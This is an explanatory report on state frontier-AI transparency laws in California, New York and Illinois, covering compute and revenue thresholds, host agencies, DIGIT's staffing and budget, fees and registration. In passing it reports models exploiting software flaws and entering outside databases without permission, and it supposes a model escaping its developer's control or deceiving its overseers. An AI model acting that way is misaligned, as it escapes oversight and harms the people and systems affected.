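# How state agencies gather compliance information from frontier AI developers

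## The laws, the offices and the companies they cover

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Each state gave the work to an existing department. California chose the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which usually deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois chose its emergency management agency. All three agencies rely on registrations, incident reports, risk summaries and the documents that companies publish, and none can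 approve or refuse a model before its release.

As of early December 2026, only California's duties are in force. New York's duties and some of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027, and the rest of Illinois's begin a year later.

### Why states want the information

A company that has just trained a model knows how it behaved in testing, which safeguards failed, and how the company's own staff are using it before release, while a state government knows roughly what the company has chosen to publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put California's law into practice, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who write detailed rules early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public unprotected. The worry has become less hypothetical, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without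 permission.

California lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and gives public bodies some means of checking. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Gavin Newsom convened. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stresses that disclosure also serves a longer-term purpose by building up the information that later AI policy will need.

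California's legislators gave a more practical reason in the findings that open the statute, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. They accepted that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". They also wanted serious incidents reported promptly, so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators took over both findings almost word for word, but shortened the second quoted phrase to "monitor effectively". That may be only an edit, but it suits a law administered by a financial regulator better than one administered by an emergency service.

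### What the thresholds catch

The three statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word. They define a foundation model as an AI model that learns from a broad range of data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (basic arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that improve a model's skills and behavior. For example, a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

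A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so the law can cover a company before its training run ends. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

A company that takes in $300 million in 2026 and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2027 is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, which the statutes define as four kinds of event, and it may not make materially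 false statements about catastrophic risk. No state requires it to register or to have a written safety framework.

Now suppose the same company takes in $600 million in 2027. Nothing changes that year, because the test looks back to the year before. On 1 January 2028 the company becomes a large frontier developer and its duties multiply:

- It must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
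- Its transparency reports must now summarize its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send each state's office an internal-use summary, normally every three months, covering its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that its own staff use.
- In New York and Illinois it must file a disclosure statement, which is the registration form, and pay a share of the office's costs.
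- In Illinois it must also hire an independent auditor each year, starting 90 days after it qualifies, which here means the end of March.

If a parent company with $250 million in revenue of its own had controlled the developer all along, their combined $550 million would have made the developer count as large from the start. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations if its biggest model stays under 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business that merely buys AI software has none either.

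A developer's location does little to exempt it from these laws. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, with exceptions for academic research at its accredited colleges and for Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets each of the three states' laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which would include effectively every major developer in the world. The law firm counted only a handful of models above the computing threshold at the time, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

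Those projections show a weakness of a fixed threshold, because computing power is a proxy for capability and can become a less accurate one as training methods improve. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to consider, among other things, whether an outsider could verify that a given company is covered. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

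All this information concerns catastrophic risk. The statutes use that term for a risk, both foreseeable and material, that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

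These conditions exclude many harms. Ten incidents with ten deaths each do not add up to a catastrophic risk, because the count is per incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. On a plain reading, a $2 billion cyberattack falls outside the second category if a criminal personally directs the model through it, since a human is overseeing the conduct. The definition also excludes bias, fraud against individuals and harm to a single user unless they reach that scale in one of the listed ways, so a state office will learn about them from these filings only incidentally.

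### How the three laws came about

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill relied much more than the present laws do on holding developers liable for harm. Critics had argued that its threshold could go out of date, covering routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), sponsors of later bills in several states put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

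California's second attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three laws with any operating record.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The signed text was quite different from California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined frontier models partly by computing cost, with a threshold of $100 million, and also covered cheaper models that learn from a frontier model's output. It set the harm threshold at 100 people and required developers to test, before deployment, whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

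Hochul's statement on the day of signing, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, already described the agreed rewrite and presented it as building on California's framework. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The new text, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article. It adopted California's thresholds and dropped the pre-deployment test, which moved the law from regulating what developers do towards regulating what they disclose. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a remarkably quick case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

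New York's law still differs on some points. Its legislators set a much shorter deadline for incident reports, required companies to register, and created the office within DFS with power to make rules. Hochul presented the office, called DIGIT, on 21 September 2026. Its registration portal has since opened, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027.

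Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its bill, SB 315, dated from January 2025 and had stalled that April. The Senate took it up again in May 2026, added four floor amendments on 21 May and passed it the same day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights a requirement that neither earlier law has, a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party. Industry opposition focused on the audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

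Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds as the other two states' laws: 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue, and more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives filings, and incident reports also go to the state's attorney general. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) misstates the damage threshold as $1 million and says New York requires a one-time audit, but the rewritten RAISE Act has no audit requirement.

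No other state had passed a comparable law by early December 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October survey from the American Enterprise Institute, covers only the same three states. Tam's *United States*, from late November, adds only Connecticut, whose narrower law covers internal channels for reporting risk and whistleblower protection. Michigan and Massachusetts have had similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists, and Congress has not enacted a federal equivalent. Three states may still be enough to set the pattern. They hold about 20% of the US population, but Illinois lawmakers estimate that they make up about 40% of the American AI market, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already calls the result a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

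### Who sends what to whom

The table follows the text of the three statutes. "Website" means that the developer publishes the document on its own site.

| Kind of information | Who owes it | California (in force) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 1 January 2027 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (disclosure statement) | Large frontier developers | No duty | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency |
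| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency |
| Transparency reports | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Website | Website | Website |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Website | Website | Website, from 1 January 2028 |
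| Independent audit | Large frontier developers | No duty | No duty | Redacted report on website and to both the agency and the attorney general, yearly from 2028 |

In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarize the assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, but the state will not require a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

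Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents in all three states. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Illinois also protects disclosures to its emergency agency. New York's RAISE Act has no clause protecting employees who make such disclosures.

Developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports, the longest documents on the list, on their websites, but they do not have to send them to a state office. The office's staff must find and read them on those websites. In New York, DIGIT may make a rule that requires companies to send in their frameworks.

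## Deciding where the office sits, who works in it and who pays

A state that passes one of these laws must first choose which department's staff will read what developers publish and file. All three states chose existing departments. New York's legislators first named the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, but about three months after the governor signed that version, a rewrite moved the work to the financial regulator.

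### Four possible hosts

The table compares the options on five points, using the agencies of the three states as models.

| | Emergency agency | Financial regulator | Attorney general | New standalone agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Disasters, some cybersecurity | Supervising companies, cybersecurity | Investigations and lawsuits | Depends on whom it hires |
| Speed | Staff on duty at all hours | Already takes cyber incident notices from banks within 72 hours | Cases take months or years | None until it has staff and systems |
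| Independence | Governor appoints the head | Governor appoints the head | Voters elect the attorney general | Depends on how the law sets up its board |
| Handling secrets | Holds threat intelligence | Holds banks' confidential records | Holds evidence from investigations | Must build secure systems |
| Writing rules | Few rules for companies | Writes and revises them routinely | Some rules, but mostly lawsuits | Must learn |

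An emergency agency can respond fastest. If a model escapes its developer's control on a Saturday night, Cal OES already has staff on duty and a list of whom to call. It also runs the state's cybersecurity center, which exchanges threat information with companies and federal agencies, so it has practice in keeping sensitive material secure. But much of what Cal OES receives under SB 53 isn't urgent. An internal-use summary normally arrives every quarter, and someone who understands AI testing has to compare it with the last one. Cal OES has little experience supervising an industry this way. It also has very little power to write rules under SB 53, beyond accepting an equivalent federal reporting requirement in place of the state's own.

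Financial regulators routinely do this kind of reading. In PYMNTS's *Adrienne Harris Reflects on Four Years of Redefining Financial Regulation*, an interview with the outgoing superintendent of DFS, the interviewer credits her department with rewriting the state's cybersecurity rules, modernizing its oversight of crypto companies and expanding into AI. DFS has also warned banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Its staff have much less practice in judging whether a developer properly tested if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The RAISE Act also does not give DFS the powers over AI developers that it has over banks, such as routine examination.

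The attorney general is the most independent of the existing offices, because a governor can't fire an elected official for refusing to go easy on a large employer. But a developer that must send its first account of an incident to the people who may sue over it has good reason to let its lawyers draft the report and to leave out the early guesses about causes that an engineer would find most useful. Illinois accepted that risk when it made its attorney general a recipient of incident reports. New York's law instead requires DIGIT's staff to consider passing reports on. The New York attorney general's new ASSET Unit will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

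A standalone agency could hire for AI expertise alone, and its managers would not have to divide their attention between AI and banks or wildfires. California came fairly close to creating one. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, although inside an existing state agency. The main argument against a new agency is that it takes time to set up. California's voters created a separate privacy regulator in November 2020, and its first substantial set of rules took effect in March 2023, about nine months after the legal deadline. New York's rewritten law takes effect only nine months after it was signed.

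### How New York moved the job to DFS

The bill that Hochul signed in December 2025 resembled the arrangement Illinois chose later. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. They also had to give both offices documentation of their safety protocols.

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she attached a memo objecting that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the memo, she also promised "a new office to receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety", according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Mondaq reports that legislators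 introduced the rewrite on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March.

The rewrite, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives the work to an unnamed office within DFS that reports to the department's superintendent. Hochul introduced the name DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) quotes her plan for a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", which would also coordinate the state's work on matters such as social media, algorithmic pricing and AI chatbots. According to the article, she gave no details of the office's structure or authority. By July, her office had decided that DIGIT would "first focus" on large frontier developers, according to its release, EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

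As a result, only the legislature can take the RAISE Act work out of DFS, but a later governor could rename DIGIT, merge it with another part of the department or have its staff spend their time on other laws.

The public case for choosing DFS is brief. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, said the department already had experience balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the plan for DIGIT on the day Hochul announced it, calling it a clear and consistent framework for businesses and residents.

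That welcome could also be a weakness, because officials who pride themselves on helping companies launch products may be slow to tell one that its safety testing is poor. PYMNTS describes the approach Asrow inherited as a "department of YES". Harris says in the interview that regulators don't have to choose between consumers and business. DFS's history gives her some support, since the license it has required of crypto companies since 2015 has a reputation as one of the strictest in the country.

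The power to write rules seems a better reason for choosing DFS than the one Asrow gave. DFS has lawyers who draft, consult on and revise rules for companies every year, while the homeland security division mostly prepares for disasters and distributes grants.

Critics have worried more about expertise than about the choice of department. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) that oversight needs independent experts with the same technical background as the companies' researchers. Otherwise, he fears, companies will "run circles around them". Snyder was supporting a bill, introduced in late October 2026, that would bring in state-licensed outside examiners and let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use. None of the four hosts employs many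 such experts, so moving the office again wouldn't help. New York's partial answer is a new research center at Binghamton University, which The Paypers reports will help DIGIT review safety frameworks.

The White House objects to state regulation as such. An official quoted in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) warned of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" that would undermine American innovation. New York removed much of the conflict by adopting California's definitions, but the states' choice of different host agencies adds a little back. After a serious incident in 2027, one developer may have to deal with emergency agencies in Sacramento and Springfield, the Illinois attorney general and a financial regulator in New York, each with its own form and contacts.

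### Who does the work

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, became deputy director for the RAISE Act. He had been general counsel and vice president of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and has taught at Fordham University's law school. His experience suits work on the registration portal, the reporting forms and the rules, but is less obviously suited to deciding whether a developer's tests could have caught a model deceiving its overseers. According to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), Asrow said the office was building a process to examine safety frameworks and emerging risks. That process will need technical experts as well as lawyers.

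In the meantime, DIGIT relies on borrowed staff. The radio station WRFA reported that DFS employees who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law when Gilman arrived, and the governor's office expected more full-time staff in the following weeks and months. Hochul also involved the state's information technology office and the homeland security division in the preparations, so the division kept a role even though it no longer receives the reports directly.

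Borrowing staff let New York start before it had recruited anyone, but those employees have other duties, and the two jobs would conflict most in an emergency. If criminals used a frontier model to attack several banks, DIGIT would need its cybersecurity specialists on the same day that the rest of DFS needed them to deal with the banks.

When the state announced Gilman's appointment, it had not disclosed how many people DIGIT will eventually employ, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* ("New York tightens control over AI"). The New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) lists Hochul's January request as $21.2 million for the new office and $7 million to support its staff. If each post costs $200,000 a year including benefits (an illustrative assumption), $7 million would pay for 35 people.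 The legislature later approved only about half of the $21.2 million, so DIGIT may well start with fewer. The staff analysis also shows DFS growing by 52 posts to 1,493, but that increase covers the whole department, and the same request expanded its insurance work.

Recruiting will be hard wherever the office sits. StateScoop reports that in a November 2026 survey of state technology chiefs, 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mainly manage their own governments' use of AI, so the survey doesn't measure how well states can regulate developers. But DIGIT will be trying to hire some of the same workers as their offices, and the companies it oversees can pay far more.

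California's SB 53 gives duties to Cal OES as a whole, without creating a named office or director to handle them. The state avoids having to set up a new unit, but the legislature and the public have no specific person to hold responsible if the summaries go unread.

### What New York is spending

The legislature gave DIGIT $10.4 million for the fiscal year that began on 1 April 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). That was $10.8 million less than Hochul had requested. DIGIT's funding equals about 2% of the $506 million that the legislature gave DFS for operations. Finance.ua reports that the money will pay for computer systems and the team that monitors compliance.

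Hochul had also wanted DIGIT to oversee data brokers, businesses that collect and sell people's personal information, so the legislature may not have halved the money for AI oversight itself. Her plan would have made data brokers register with DFS and honor requests to delete data, but the legislature dropped it from the same budget. Hochul's office gave no estimate of what the data-broker work would cost, so it is unclear how much of the $10.8 million reduction came from dropping that work and how much was a cut to the RAISE Act work.

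The $10.4 million is also mostly a start-up budget. DIGIT will handle live reports for only the last three months of New York's fiscal year, which ends on 31 March. A full year with more staff could cost more, even without the one-off expense of building a portal. If legislators pass the expanded bill that Snyder supports, DIGIT would also need people who can judge when a limit on a developer's computing power is justified, which is much harder than receiving forms.

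California doesn't charge developers a fee, so Cal OES's SB 53 work has to compete for money with everything else in the state budget, including the agency's core work on fires and earthquakes. In a year with bad wildfires and little trouble from AI, the wildfires would probably come first. Illinois, like New York, makes large frontier developers pay a share of the cost.

### How developers share the bill

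New York's law requires DFS to charge large frontier developers, "in pro rata shares", for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Direct costs exist only because of the law, such as Gilman's salary or the registration portal. An indirect cost is a share of something the whole department uses, such as office space, payroll staff or the superintendent's time.

This division matters when the office borrows staff. DFS charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. If a cybersecurity specialist spends two days a week on the RAISE Act, DFS should charge 40% of that person's pay to AI developers. Otherwise, the banks would pay for AI oversight. DFS will need similar records if DIGIT takes on chatbots or social media, because the law lets it charge frontier developers only for the RAISE Act work.

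"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the law doesn't specify in proportion to what, and it doesn't set a cap. The governor's September announcement gave no amounts either, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*. DIGIT could settle the question with a rule.

Suppose eight developers register and DFS has to recover the full $10.4 million from them. The number of developers and their revenue shares in the table are invented.

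| Developer | Share of combined revenue | Fee if all pay equally | Fee in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $1.3 million | $4.16 million |
| B | 25% | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
| C | 15% | $1.3 million | $1.56 million |
| D | 10% | $1.3 million | $1.04 million |
| E | 5% | $1.3 million | $520,000 |
| F | 3% | $1.3 million | $312,000 |
| G | 1.4% | $1.3 million | $145,600 |
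| H | 0.6% | $1.3 million | $62,400 |

A developer with less than one-eighth of the combined revenue pays less under the revenue method than under an equal fee, and the difference is large for the smallest companies. If the eight together take in $100 billion, an equal fee is about 0.2% of H's $600 million revenue and about 0.003% of A's $40 billion. Under the revenue method, each company pays about 0.01%. Any company big enough to be covered could easily pay either fee, so the choice of formula matters mainly for fairness.

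Fewer registrations would raise each company's share. In its article on the December bill, Alston & Bird listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the companies whose models the law covered. If only those five registered, an equal share would be $2.08 million.

DFS already uses two methods to charge the industries it supervises. New York's Financial Services Law divides the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums that insurers collect in the state, while for banks it lets the superintendent decide what is just and reasonable. For AI developers, revenue is the obvious equivalent of premiums, but DFS would have to choose between total revenue and AI revenue. Suppose a technology group has $300 billion in revenue, $10 billion of it from AI, and an AI company has $30 billion, all from AI. The group would pay ten times as much as the AI company if DFS counted total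 revenue, but only a third as much if it counted AI revenue alone. The frontier AI law counts affiliates' revenue when it decides whether a developer is large, but it doesn't apply that test to the fee.

Charging each developer for the hours staff spend on it would be a mistake, though it might look fairer. A developer that reported more incidents would get a bigger bill, which could make developers less willing to report, and the office depends on that willingness.

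The law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share. If a company misses a payment, the office can hold a hearing and order it to pay an amount equal to what it owes.

The fee spares taxpayers the cost of DIGIT's RAISE Act work, but it doesn't guarantee the office's budget. Legislators still decide how much DIGIT may spend, and in May 2026 they approved about half of what Hochul had requested, even though the law signed in March made developers responsible for the cost of that work. The fee does weaken one argument for future cuts, since reducing DIGIT's budget would save money for developers rather than the public.

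The Office of Thrift Supervision shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the companies it oversees. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, had paid between 12% and 15% of the regulator's income, according to a US Senate investigation published in 2011. The investigators found that the regulator had identified serious problems at the bank for years and done little about them. Developer A's share in the table above is much larger, at 40% of the cost.

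New York's arrangement has two protections that the federal one lacked. A savings bank could change its charter and pay its fees to a different regulator, as lenders sometimes did, but an AI developer can avoid DIGIT only by keeping its frontier models out of New York. DIGIT's total income also doesn't depend on any one company. If Developer A left, DFS would still have to recover $10.4 million, and under the revenue method Developer D's bill would rise from $1.04 million to $1.73 million.

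The companies are more likely to exert influence through the legislature in Albany. A handful of well-funded companies will see the cost of every extra examiner on their own bills, which gives them a reason to tell legislators that the office is too big. A bank regulator's costs are spread across hundreds of institutions, most of which have little at stake in any one decision. DIGIT could make such complaints easier to judge by publishing its formula and an itemized account of its spending, which the law does not require.

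## Finding and registering the developers

A bank regulator rarely has to search for banks, because a company needs a government charter before it can take deposits. Anyone with enough chips can train a frontier model without a charter, and a developer's own staff are the first to know whether its computing power and revenue have passed the legal thresholds. New York and Illinois therefore require large frontier developers to identify themselves to the state, but California doesn't.

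### What New York makes developers file

New York's legislators added registration rules when they rewrote the RAISE Act, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The rules are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate reproduces in *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

Under New York's RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its fee. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the developer must file the statement before starting any of those activities.

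The three verbs cover different stages of a model's development and use. Suppose a large company trains its first frontier model in a Texas data center. If some of the engineers work in Manhattan, the company is developing the model partly in New York and should file before the training run starts. If the whole team is in Texas, it could apparently finish the run and use the model internally for months without any obligation to New York, as long as it kept the model out of the state.

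Nothing in section 1428 lets DIGIT refuse a developer that files a complete and accurate statement and pays, whereas DFS investigates crypto companies that apply for its license and can turn them down.

The statement must include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
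- names and contact details for a main contact and two backups, who take questions from DIGIT and other government bodies.

If a developer or its ultimate parent is private, the developer must list every person or organization that beneficially owns 5% or more of it, meaning that they ultimately benefit from the stake, whoever holds it on paper. It must also list those who gave up such a stake in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. If a founder owns 30% of a private developer, a cloud company 12% and an investment fund 4.9%, the developer names the founder and the cloud company. If the same developer were publicly traded, it would name nobody. The practical difference is smaller, because federal securities rules already require investors to disclose stakes of more than 5% in public companies.

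A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. Private AI companies may have to renew more often because of new investors than because of the two-year deadline. A company that registers in December 2026 and sells 8% of its shares to a new investor in March 2027 would probably have to file again soon after the sale. But if it trained a model ten times as large as its last one, none of the information on the statutory list would change, and it wouldn't have to renew.

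### The portal and the list of registrants

DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That gave companies just over seven weeks to register by 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, someone at the company gets access to the portal, confirms that they have authority to act for the developer, and submits the disclosure information. Confirming authority should make it harder for an outsider or a junior employee to register a company or replace its emergency contacts.

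DIGIT will also receive incident reports through a secure portal, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) ("New York will require OpenAI and Anthropic to report within 72 hours"). Staff at developers that register early should therefore already have a working login if they need to report an incident.

DIGIT had not published any registrant's name by early December. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found in mid-November that neither the law nor the governor's announcement named a covered company, and that the portal required a login. News reports have named OpenAI and Anthropic because both are obvious candidates, but those reports don't show that either has filed.

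Section 1428 requires DIGIT to maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, starting on 1 January with the rest of the law. The section sets no deadline for the first version and no schedule for updates. DIGIT must leave the contact details off the published list. The law neither requires nor forbids publishing addresses or owners.

The list could help DIGIT find companies that haven't filed. Research groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates of how much computing power companies used to train their models, and anyone could compare those estimates with the list. An employee who knows their company has trained a frontier model could notice that its name is missing. New York can penalize a company that fails to register, including by fining it $1,000 a day, but a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would do so, Infobae reports.

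### How California manages without a register

Cal OES learns that a company considers itself covered when the company sends it something or publishes a document that SB 53 requires. A large developer that posts a frontier AI framework effectively announces that it is covered, so Cal OES staff could compile most of a register by checking company websites. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

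That is probably good enough for the best-known companies, but when a company sends nothing, Cal OES can't easily tell why. Suppose it receives internal-use summaries from six companies one quarter and nothing from a seventh that is also training large models. The seventh may have less than $500 million in revenue, may have stayed under 10^26 operations, or may be breaking the law. If the same seven companies had registered in New York and only six sent summaries, DIGIT would know which company to contact.

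A company that has filed a disclosure statement as a large frontier developer will find it hard to argue after an incident that it never thought the law applied to it. The filing also gives DIGIT three people to contact on the day of the incident.

New York has the same problem as California with a company that never registers. A company that decides it is outside the law doesn't have to tell DIGIT or explain its reasoning. National Law Review advises developers to write a coverage memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. That memorandum would be more useful to DIGIT than anything on the statutory list, but section 1428 doesn't require companies to write one or hand it over.

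### What an office still can't see

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company used in a training run by multiplying four numbers: the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the average fraction of that maximum speed the chips achieved. The last is usually the hardest to find.

Suppose reporters learn that a company trained a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Large training runs achieve much less than that. At 30% of full speed, the total is 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. At 40%, it is 1.04 × 10^26, and the company is a frontier developer. The company's engineers can look up the total, but even with this much information, a state official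 couldn't tell whether it passed the threshold. The official would also have to guess how much computation the company used afterwards for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which counts toward the total.

This uncertainty matters for companies near the threshold, which are also the ones officials are least likely to have heard of. A model trained with 10^27 operations is clearly over the threshold either way.

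Revenue is easier to check for public companies, which publish audited accounts, than for private ones, which usually don't have to. The affiliate rule makes this harder because officials may need to know who controls a company before they can add up the right revenues. New York's statutory list of owners will help a little, but it doesn't include voting rights, and a 12% investor may or may not control a company.

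Unreleased models are a bigger gap. DIGIT can tell from the contents the statute requires in a disclosure statement that a company says it is a large frontier developer, but not how many frontier models it has or whether its most capable one is still in testing. Companies' quarterly summaries will give the office some information about models they use internally, but it has no separate inventory to compare the summaries with.

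DIGIT could fix much of this itself, because section 1428 lets it prescribe the form and says that a statement "shall contain all the information required by the office". It could ask for a list of every frontier model a company has trained or begun to train, with the computing power used for each. A new model would then probably count as a material change to the reported information, so companies would have to update their filings more often.

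Companies would object that their training plans are among their most valuable secrets. DIGIT could limit the harm from a leak by asking for ranges, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 operations", which would confirm that a company is covered without telling a competitor much. It could also ask for revenue in bands, although a company close to $500 million would have to be more exact.

### Foreign developers, modified models and growing companies

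Foreign companies may have to register, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model operating even partly in New York, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. For example, a Shenzhen company with $2 billion in revenue and no American office would have to register if New Yorkers used its chatbot app, which runs on a frontier model. The form would be short, with one foreign address and three contacts, and section 1428 doesn't require any of the contacts to live in the United States. Persuading the company to file would be harder, since New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

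Suppose the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and a New York hospital downloads them and runs the model on its own computers. The Shenzhen company has arguably deployed the model in New York, even though it isn't operating it there. California's law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, and New York took most of its definitions from California. The hospital doesn't have to register, because using another company's model doesn't by itself make the hospital a frontier developer. If the developer ignores the law, nobody running the model in New York has to tell DIGIT about it.

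Companies that modify someone else's model raise a different problem. Later fine-tuning counts towards a model's total computing power, so a model can cross the threshold in stages. But National Law Review summarizes the definition of a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using, or intending to use, the threshold amount of computing power. In the table, company A trains an open model and company B trains it further.

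| A's original training | B's further training | Total | Who is a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 3.01 × 10^26 | A |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | A and B |
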